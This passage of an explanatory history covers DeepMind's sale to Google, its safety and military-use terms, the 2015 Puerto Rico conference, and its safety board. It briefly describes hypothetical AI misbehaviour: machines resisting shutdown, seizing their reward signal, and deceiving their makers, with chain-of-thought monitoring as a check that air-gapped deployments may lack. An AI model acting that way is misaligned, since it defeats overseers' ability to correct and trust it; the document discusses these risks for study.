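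Neither Tesla nor SpaceX is the buyer in any of these accounts, although people sometimes describe the bid as a plan to merge DeepMind into one of Musk's companies. He proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla several years later, and it would be easy to confuse the two episodes.

Hassabis turned Musk down mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power, according to *Book review*. The reviewer adds that Musk's ability to raise the money without Thiel looked doubtful, and that sources conflict on which offer would have left DeepMind more independent. Later events mostly support Hassabis's judgement about money. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in July 2017, in emails published by OpenAI, that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though he believed that AGI would cost less than $10 billion in hardware. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first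 years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, while Google had offered $650 million for DeepMind.

The reviewer points out that OpenAI and another laboratory, Anthropic, did eventually raise enough money as independent companies. But much of it came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they still depended on big technology companies even though they avoided a sale. It is impossible to tell whether Musk would have been a safer owner. His recorded objection was about who would control AI, and Isaacson does not mention Musk offering to accept any limits on his own control.

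### "One mind to rule the world"

According to Mallaby, Musk was still bitter a year after the refusal, and took the attitude that if he couldn't build AI himself, nobody should. He called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on.

Musk's private emails show a more serious fear. In 2016, soon after co-founding OpenAI, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* reports. The phrase is a hostile description, from outside the laboratory, of something close to the single-laboratory plan. By then he and Altman had concluded that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under corporate control, because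 they could check one another. Having many systems addresses the worry about a dictator, but it also gives more people the chance to build something dangerous by accident.

The best-known expression of the fear, that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", comes from an email that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk while they were all arguing about who should run OpenAI. Tom's Hardware wrongly attributes the words to Musk. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* dates the email to 20 September 2017. Sutskever and Brockman described the fear as Musk's and said they shared it. But they also told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They had their own stake in that negotiation, but they had a point,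 because Musk's objection to a dictatorship should also have applied to his own control.

The lawsuit that brought these emails to light went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On the stand, Musk traced OpenAI to Page rather than Hassabis. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* and Fortune (2026) both report that he said OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. Yet Brockman testified that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times", according to AIChief, and PC Gamer found fear of Hassabis throughout the court documents. In one, the writer saw little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's promises, so the court did not have to decide whether Musk was right about Hassabis, and the emails show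 how strongly he held the fear without showing that it was justified.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. Late that year he told its leaders that he would compete through Tesla instead, whose cash flow might pay for hardware with a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". A few weeks later he wrote to them that, without dramatic changes, he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he added. He no longer owned any of DeepMind and had no say in what it did.

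## The safety terms of the sale to Google

DeepMind's early investors are not known to have attached any safety conditions to their money. When the company was sold to Google in January 2014, its founders wanted a ban on military use of their technology, a safety board with outsiders on it, and a way to keep any AGI they built out of Google's sole control. Google agreed to all three in some form. The sale was the most likely point for fear of AGI to lead to binding limits on DeepMind, because Google had accepted terms and lawyers had written down at least some of them.

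### Page's offer and Suleyman's bluff

Larry Page tried to persuade Hassabis to sell to Google at a party in June 2013. By Hassabis's account, Page said that Hassabis might be able to build a company as large as Google himself, but that doing so would take up most of his career. Page argued that if Hassabis really wanted AGI, he could use what Page had already built.

According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, however, funding had become uncomfortable by then. Perhaps both accounts are true, and DeepMind could pay salaries for a while but could not pay for the computers that AGI would need. Hassabis had also spent seven years running a games studio, so he knew how much of his time designing games would take.

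Facebook also wanted DeepMind and reportedly offered the founders more money. With two bidders, the founders could ask for terms that sellers rarely request. Suleyman pressed for independent oversight of the technology and bluffed that billionaires were ready to support DeepMind if Google refused. The bluff was partly true, because Musk did attempt a rival bid that winter, though he probably could not have matched Google. Google probably would not have proposed independent oversight itself, since Suleyman resorted to a bluff to press for it.

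The founders also made these demands to keep control of their company. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the deal, and that he wanted Google's cash and computing power without giving up that control. A founder unconcerned about extinction might have asked for much the same terms to stay independent. The ban on military use is harder to explain this way, because it limited what anyone, including DeepMind, could do with the technology.

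### What Google agreed to

The ban on military and intelligence uses has the strongest source of the safety terms, because Hassabis negotiated the sale and described the ban on the record. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes his description of the acquisition agreement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026): "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders do not know its exact wording, whether the ban had an end date, or who could waive it.

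The public first heard of the safety board through a leak. On 26 January 2014 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* could not say who would sit on the board, how Google would structure it or when anyone would consult it. Hassabis confirmed later that year that he was setting up the board, but its powers remained unclear.

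The founders were to sit on the board alongside outsiders. Including the founders made sense as a safeguard against Google, since they could stop their new owner from misusing their work, but less sense as a safeguard against DeepMind itself, because the people building AGI would help judge whether it was safe. The outsiders mattered most for the risk community's main fear, which was of a machine escaping the control of even careful developers.

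The third term stayed secret until 2019, when Hodson revealed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers had drawn it up, and both companies had signed it in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Hodson's source for this was one anonymous person familiar with the transaction, who also said that the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing". A second anonymous source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

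Hodson names a document and describes who drafted it, so he probably did not misunderstand a vague promise. The claim about the document's strength is less certain. Somebody close to a deal may overrate what it achieved, and the founders had reasons to want their staff and the public to believe that Google could not simply take over their work.

A leak, a promise and a contract differ in who can hold Google to them. The leak bound nobody, though it made it more embarrassing for Google to drop the board quietly. The parties to a contract can enforce it in court, but they can also agree to change it without anyone else's consent. By Hodson's account, the parties here were DeepMind and Google, which owned DeepMind after the sale.

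Sources also differ on the price. The Information reported more than $500 million and Popular Science about $500 million, while Hodson gives $600 million. Later accounts give $650 million, close to the £400 million in a Business Insider headline at the exchange rate of the time. The lowest figures come from the first days after the leak, so the later ones are probably more accurate.

### What the terms cost

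Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, has said that the structure reduced Google's control, which a buyer spending more than half a billion dollars usually wants to keep. Harrison had less reason than the founders to exaggerate the concession, because his side made it.

But Google gave up control over technology that did not exist. The board and the Review Agreement would begin to cost it money only if DeepMind succeeded, perhaps decades later. Google's leaders also seem to have already shared the founders' worry, so they may have wanted such precautions anyway. If Page did call Musk a "speciesist", though, he might have accepted a safety board mainly because the sellers insisted on one.

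The founders may have given up more. If Facebook did offer them a bigger payout, they turned it down for a deal with safety terms, which is the nearest thing in these years to a financial sacrifice for safety. But Google also offered computing power, a separate existence for DeepMind and a base in London, all of which Hassabis wanted, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference they paid for safety. They still did well from the sale. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million by 2019.

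The sale also sped up the work that the terms were meant to make safe. DeepMind had started with £2 million. In 2017, according to Hodson, it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million, which Alphabet could easily afford. This suited the single-laboratory plan. By the standard of the founders' 2015 essay, which welcomed slow progress, the deal added some oversight but left fewer years to prepare.

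Enforcement depended on the creation of AGI, which nobody had defined in public. If DeepMind built a program that could do nine office jobs out of ten, the founders might call it AGI and send it to the panel, while Google might call it a product and put it on sale. Hodson does not report who would settle such a dispute. The question is less remote now. In an August 2026 memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand". It is not public whether the Review Agreement is still in force, and the safety board is known to have met only once.

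There is little sign that the two AGI terms changed what DeepMind built. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with the laboratory. That could mean the terms worked, or that Google was content to wait while DeepMind produced research and good publicity.

### The ban on military use, 2014 to 2025

The ban on military use was the only term that could take effect at once, because an army can use AI that is far short of general intelligence. The ban ruled out little in 2014, since DeepMind's software was mostly for games and e-commerce and was unlikely to interest an army.

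The ban also covered only DeepMind. Google could still sell its other technology to the military, and it took part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, until employees protested. In 2018 it gave up that contract and published a set of AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons mainly intended to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. If so, they passed the test of sacrifice more clearly than anything in the 2014 deal, though Google's own staff forced the company to adopt them and the risk community had little to do with it.

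DeepMind also signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed it too, as did Jeff Dean, then a senior AI researcher at Google. Both 2018 promises were narrower than the ban in the 2014 sale. Neither would stop DeepMind from writing a program that helps an army plan its supplies, which the ban would forbid as Hassabis describes it.

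| Year | Commitment | What it ruled out | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Acquisition agreement, as Hassabis describes it | Any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Text unpublished; Turner considers it broken |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | Weapons mainly intended to injure people; some surveillance | Google removed both bans in 2025 |
| 2018 | Pledge by DeepMind, its founders and others | Any part in lethal autonomous weapons | Turner considers it apparently broken |
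| 2026 | Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon | Nothing binding, according to Turner | In force |

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, before the ban's fate was publicly disputed, DeepMind employees objected to Google's contracts to supply AI and cloud computing to the Israeli military. They argued that any involvement with military organisations or weapons makers contradicted DeepMind's mission and Google's AI principles (TechBriefly, 2024).

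On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He later claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner's article places the remark in an interview. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes similar comments at a staff meeting, so he may have made the claim more than once.

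Hassabis argues that Google still weighs each use and goes ahead only if "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms", and that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replies that a principle has to be settled beforehand, because its purpose is to stop people from arguing their way around it when the time comes. Turner is right that the two statements conflict. Replacing a flat ban with case-by-case judgement is a change of principle. A company may reasonably decide that the ban was a mistake, and Hassabis could have defended that decision openly.

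### The 2026 agreement

Google's work for the Pentagon grew quickly after that. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records in which the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, had to sue the government to get the records.

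The Pentagon then pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other customers. Google signed. In the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release of 1 May 2026, officials named it among eight companies whose AI the military would use on those networks. (The Trump administration had renamed the Department of Defense.)

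The terms of Google's agreement are public only through a leak to The Information. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract describes mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons as improper uses of the AI if they lack "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the leak, according to The Jerusalem Post, and a Google spokesperson described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. If the reported wording is accurate, the contract states Google's preferences about military use but gives Google no power to enforce them.

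Google defends the agreement as ordinary support for national security. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson cited uses such as logistics, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance. Hassabis said the 2014 ban covered all military purposes, which include maintaining an army's vehicles, even though such work sounds harmless compared with autonomous weapons.

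Fortune (2026) describes a better argument for Google. Several rivals had accepted similar terms, and refusing could have brought serious legal and business risks, as the treatment of Anthropic showed. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposed limits and that Musk's company xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks a refusal by Google, on top of Anthropic's, could still have made the rest of the industry more willing to resist, which is possible but can't be tested now.

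It is harder to say whether Google broke its contract with DeepMind's founders than whether it abandoned the spirit of the deal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined laboratory builds the Gemini models that the agreement covers. Most people would say that Gemini comes "out of DeepMind", but Google's lawyers might answer that the ban applied only to the old company's work. The founders had the best claim to complain in 2026, but Suleyman had left Google, and Hassabis and Legg still worked there. No account of the dispute describes any of them trying to enforce the ban.

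### Turner's resignation

Turner had tried to stop the agreement from inside. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body to advise on military deals, and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates looked at the proposal, but Turner writes that the senior staff never gave him a verdict. Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas. More than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed the agreement anyway, and Turner left on 9 June without another job.

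He had also hoped that Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon but stayed when Google signed its deal with the Pentagon. He left in August to start a company that Google is investing in. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured the 2018 pledge by leaving, but he admits there is no public evidence that Dean left because of the deal. Axios reports that Dean wanted more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

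A second DeepMind resignation followed in October, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the AI researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. She objected to harm that people might do with AI now. She and Turner both resigned over a limit that the sale's negotiators had asked for, though neither had taken part in the negotiations.

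Google has kept some of its limits. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that soldiers could direct by voice. Turner credits the company for this but points out that a review can only block uses that Google knows about. On a classified network, Google may never learn whether its AI helped choose a target.

Turner applies the same point to the risk community's original fear. One of the best ways to catch an AI that is deceiving its makers is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Turner expects Google's safety case for advanced models to rely heavily on this monitoring. He suspects that the military will run Gemini on machines cut off from Google, where no trained person would read the chain of thought. He is guessing about a secret system, and the military could train its own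 monitors. But if he is right, the ban would have kept DeepMind's AI out of one of the places where a dangerous system is hardest to catch.

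## The Puerto Rico conference, January 2015

A year after the sale to Google, DeepMind's three founders helped organise a private conference on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded in 2014, held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The volunteers who ran the institute under its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, wanted people building AI to spend a few days with those worried about it.

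Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, paid for the whole conference, and 79 people took part, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk came, along with economists, lawyers, computer scientists and several people from Google, including its general counsel, Kent Walker. The group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) also shows Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman were three of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee, which gave DeepMind more members than any other organisation. None of the published accounts describes what the three men did on the committee, so they could have done anything from choosing the speakers to only lending their names.

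The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. They called this "Chatham House Rules", although the usual Chatham House Rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. The secrecy let somebody like Hassabis discuss superintelligence without the risk of news stories about killer robots, but it also meant that nobody outside the room could hold him to what he said.

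### Hassabis in the morning, Legg in the afternoon

Saturday's talks began with an overview and then covered the economy, and Monday's covered law and ethics. The two sessions closest to DeepMind's business were on Sunday, separated by lunch and free time on the beach.

Hassabis spoke in the morning session, "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" The other speakers were Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers asked whether anyone would build human-level AI, how soon, and whether they would engineer it or copy a whole brain. They postponed questions about ethics, and about whether the machines would have goals, until four o'clock.

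The four o'clock session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave talks on what might follow such an explosion and whether people could contain the resulting machine or make it friendly. Legg sat on the panel with Yudkowsky, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Vernor Vinge, who had written about a coming technological singularity in 1993.

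The timetable shows only what the organisers planned, so it does not establish that Hassabis talked about building AGI and left the danger to others. The organisers made the same division for every speaker, and he could have spent his time on safety regardless. Their lists of panellists were incomplete, so he may also have joined the afternoon discussion. The institute posted no slides for his talk or for three of the other sixteen, including Musk's. Hassabis may have refused permission, or he may have had no slides.

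The division between the morning and afternoon sessions was awkward. If Bruere was right that safety has to wait for understanding, the afternoon's speakers needed answers from the morning. Legg was on the panel, which at least gave them someone from a laboratory that was trying to build the technology they were discussing.

### What the open letter asked for

The institute published an open letter shortly after the conference. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed it, including all three DeepMind founders, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year and now has 11,251. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul of DeepMind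 among the prominent names. Hinton, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed too.

The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge. They recommended more research on making it robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published in revised form as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell is a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. The three thanked Hassabis, among others, for feedback.

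For the near term, they suggested studying unemployment, liability for accidents, autonomous weapons and privacy, and they divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means choosing requirements that don't produce unwanted behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
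- Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The long-term list applied the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks, and it contained recognisable ideas from the risk community. Russell and colleagues argued that such machines could have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, as in the example of the machine that keeps a city's electricity running. They wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people tried to shut them down or change their goals. If that failed, they thought researchers might need secure "containers" for systems they did not trust. They also expected very capable programs that learn from rewards to try to seize control of the reward signal. DeepMind's Atari program learned from rewards, so the warning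 applied to more powerful versions of the laboratory's own method.

To justify the expense, Russell and colleagues compared it to home insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably never burn down. They argued that the chance of human-level AI only had to be more than negligible, and that experts had been badly wrong before. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The argument is a good answer to sceptics who see no point in spending anything, but the insurance comparison fits DeepMind less well, because homeowners aren't trying to start a fire. For founders who were trying to build human-level AI, endorsing a "modest investment" in safety was a small commitment.

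### What it left alone

Neither the letter nor the list of priorities limits work to make AI systems more capable. The signatories did not promise to slow down, to stop at some level of ability, to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety or to let outsiders inspect their systems. Russell and colleagues came closest to proposing limits when they asked whether autonomous weapons should be banned and suggested comparing government policies by how enforceable they were. But they presented both as subjects for research, and they counted it in a policy's favour if it avoided "stifling desirable technology development". They also vigorously denied that their agenda was "anti-AI". Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* noted that the signatories weren't calling for a ban on AI research.

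There was a good case for asking so little, because safety research was a fringe subject in 2015. Young computer scientists were more likely to take it up once leading professors and the heads of big laboratories had called it important, and many of those people would not have signed a demand to slow down. Russell and colleagues were similarly careful about the intelligence explosion, quoting an earlier panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical about it but still wanted more research.

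The drawback of the conference's open letter was that an AI company could sign it without changing anything. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. DeepMind's founders could hardly have signed something like that in 2015 and continued as before.

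### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. The letter probably helped prompt the gift, although Musk was already an adviser to the institute and might have given the money without it.

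The institute offered about $6 million in a first round, and some 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the proposals with the help of Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy judged that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals and added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners. The institute has given the total as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the grants itemised in its annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

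Of that sum, $4.8 million went to 32 research projects. Russell, who had sat on the conference's organising committee, won the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how machines could learn human values. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, received $250,000 for work that included simple models of corrigible systems. Other grants paid for research on financial markets, self-driving cars and weapons. By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy led by Bostrom. In the centre's abstract, Bostrom's team used much stronger language than the open letter, warning of the dangers of "unregulated and unconstrained development" and arguing that safety strategies had to be ready before superhuman AI became feasible.

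DeepMind, a company owned by Google, could not apply for this money because the institute had limited the competition to "academic and other non-profit institutions". People connected with DeepMind still benefited a little. The list of publications in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and DeepMind's Orseau. The programme also helped pay for a workshop at New York University in January 2016, where Hassabis spoke on artificial general intelligence and how he hoped to achieve it. A participant described one of the public sessions, with Hassabis on the panel, as "generally very up-beat".

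Musk's $10 million gift was about 1.5% of the $650 million that Google reportedly paid for DeepMind, and he required the institute to spread the first $6 million evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy found that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that was central to DeepMind's work, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. It suspected that pressure to keep budgets small had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions. The competition gave safety researchers in universities their first dedicated funding, but company laboratories with far more money were building the most capable systems, and the competition did not pay those laboratories to study them.

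### What the founders had agreed to

Most of the people who later described the conference in public had helped to run it or supported its aims. The Future of Life Institute credits it with the open letter, the research priorities and Musk's donation. Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, were pleased to see the AI community accept research they had long pushed for. Open Philanthropy criticised parts of the grant competition but still thought the conference had brought together an impressive group and produced a decisive result. They had good reason to be satisfied, because they had set out to make a neglected subject respectable. None of them reports what DeepMind's founders said in Puerto Rico or mentions any promise by DeepMind.

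The conference may have helped DeepMind recruit researchers. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and one of the local organisers, was then at Harvard and later joined DeepMind to work on safety. János Kramár, who did much of the early work on the research priorities, also went to DeepMind, and Shanahan became a senior scientist there. They might have gone anyway, since DeepMind was one of the most attractive employers in the field. Orseau already worked there, and his interest in how intelligent agents might go wrong began before the conference. Russell and colleagues cite a 2012 paper he co-wrote on agents that are part of the world they reason about, a problem they wanted more people to study.

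Signing the letter required little of the founders. They agreed in it that safety research was important, which they already believed, and other people paid for the research that followed. Nobody could enforce the letter, and DeepMind could publish, hire and train larger systems as before without violating it. In this respect it was weaker than the terms of the sale to Google, which were at least a contract. Its one advantage was that it was public, so an employee or a journalist could point to the founders' signatures and ask publicly what DeepMind was doing to make sure its systems did what people wanted.

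Musk and Sutskever had signed as well, and nothing in the letter discouraged them from co-founding OpenAI later that year.

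## The safety board and its one known meeting

DeepMind's safety board met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale to Google. Musk hosted the meeting in a conference room beside his office at SpaceX, overlooking the rocket factory where Hassabis had talked to him about AI three years earlier. Metz and colleagues base their account on three unnamed people familiar with the meeting. Isaacson, who calls the body a "safety council", tells the story in an order that would put the meeting before May 2015. The August date is probably more reliable, since Isaacson may have grouped events by theme.

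Page attended for Google with his co-founder Sergey Brin and the company's chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Musk; Reid Hoffman, who had been at PayPal with Musk and later co-founded LinkedIn; and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies existential risk. Isaacson also mentions "a few others". Ord was the only publicly named outsider who had made a career of studying the danger. He also had ties to DeepMind, and had been visiting it "for the better part of a decade", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that later interviewed him.

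### Pitchforks

The founders told the board that they were pushing ahead with their work and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He expected AI to spread disinformation on a huge scale and to put so many people out of work that they would turn on Google. He argued that the company would have to give up part of its fortune to help provide a universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they have a job.

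Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away. Earlier waves of machinery had not left most people without work, which supported Page's view. But those machines each did a few tasks, and DeepMind was trying to build one that could do nearly any task.

In the published accounts of the meeting, only Suleyman's proposal asked Google to give something up. Metz and colleagues do not mention any discussion of extinction, or of what DeepMind should do if it built a system too dangerous to use. The members may have discussed both, and the sources may just have remembered the pitchforks best. Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans, so they presumably heard about more than jobs.

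### Musk against Page

Musk and Page had quarrelled about AI at Musk's birthday party, which Metz and colleagues date to about a month earlier. Page described a future in which people merged with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources, with the best winning. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Musk later said that Page calling him a speciesist was "the last straw".

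A safety board can work when its members disagree about how likely a disaster is, because new evidence may bring them closer together, but Musk and Page disagreed about what would count as a disaster. If DeepMind had reported that its systems might one day push people aside and run the world themselves, Musk would have wanted to stop the work. Page, who according to Isaacson saw machines surpassing people as the next stage of evolution, might have seen no reason to. More research would not have settled this disagreement, and none of the accounts describes a voting rule or a chairman with the power to decide.

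The quarrel is only part of the explanation, though. Musk and Page were still willing to meet in August, and in Fortune's summary of Musk's account, Page refused to see him after a later dispute over Sutskever. Schmidt, who had no known part in the quarrel, also dismissed Suleyman's worries. Google's leaders owned the laboratory and did not think it had a problem that needed a board.

### Guests who owed DeepMind nothing

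Tallinn had expected something different. In The Guardian's January 2017 article *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, he said DeepMind had turned down a better financial offer partly because Google promised a "neutral" board to oversee its operations, though he added that he had not been privy to the negotiations. He considered such boards "a partial solution" to the problem of leaving powerful AI to the highest bidder.

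Few people at the SpaceX meeting were neutral. DeepMind's founders and Google's leaders were there to oversee their own laboratory. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind about 18 months earlier because he didn't want Page to control it.

Inviting Musk still made some sense. An outsider who would contradict Page to his face had to be someone who didn't need Google's money or goodwill, and few people needed them less than Musk. He also cared about the danger and knew DeepMind as a former shareholder. But his wealth also meant that he could compete with Google. Hoffman had the money to do so too, though no account suggests that he had planned to before the meeting.

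Company directors usually owe the company a duty of loyalty, so a director who used its confidential plans to start a competitor could expect a lawsuit. None of the accounts mentions such a duty for members of the safety board, or a promise to keep DeepMind's plans private.

DeepMind's separate board for its health projects, which first met in June 2016, had a more sensible arrangement. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, formerly the National Health Service's "kidney tsar". Suleyman said that they would have no contracts or pay and could speak publicly. DeepMind planned for them to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Having no obligations to DeepMind helped them, because their job was to tell the public what they found. The people at the SpaceX meeting had the same freedom, but they heard confidential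 plans and told the public nothing.

### The founding of OpenAI

Musk and Altman launched OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind, in December 2015. Its backers, who pledged $1 billion, included Thiel, who had been DeepMind's first major investor, and Musk and Hoffman, who sat on DeepMind's safety board. Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him. Lashinsky (2015) wrote about their funding that week in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google with a salary of $1.9 million, according to Fortune.

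The betrayal probably began before the meeting. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, opens in May 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether they should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", the same model Hassabis had in mind. In June he sent Musk an outline of the laboratory, and Musk agreed with it.

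If Metz and colleagues have the date right, Musk was already discussing a competitor when he hosted DeepMind's board. In a way this makes his conduct worse, because he was not a disinterested adviser when he heard DeepMind's plans. It also weakens the claim that those plans gave him the idea for a competitor. The plans may have been useful to OpenAI, but no published account identifies anything OpenAI copied.

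Musk told Isaacson that he and his partners wanted "something like a Linux version of AI" that no single person or corporation controlled. Linux is an operating system whose code anyone can read, change and share. Musk has also said he told Page that a "countervailing force" would have been unnecessary if Page had been less "cavalier about AI safety". Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby gave a less generous summary of the founders' argument, saying they claimed that Google was an "evil, profit-making company" and that they would be more virtuous.

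Whatever their motives, the meeting gave them some support. The safety board was where outsiders could press Google's leaders, and those leaders had dismissed a talk about unemployment. An outsider could reasonably doubt that they would accept limits on something far more valuable. Isaacson writes that Musk came away with contempt for the board and began hosting dinners on how to counter Google.

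But Musk is not known to have asked for a stronger board before he gave up on this one, and starting a second laboratory did not limit what the first could do. OpenAI's early plans had a similar weakness. In his June outline, Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. That would have moved control of AGI from a single company to a handful of rich men. In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

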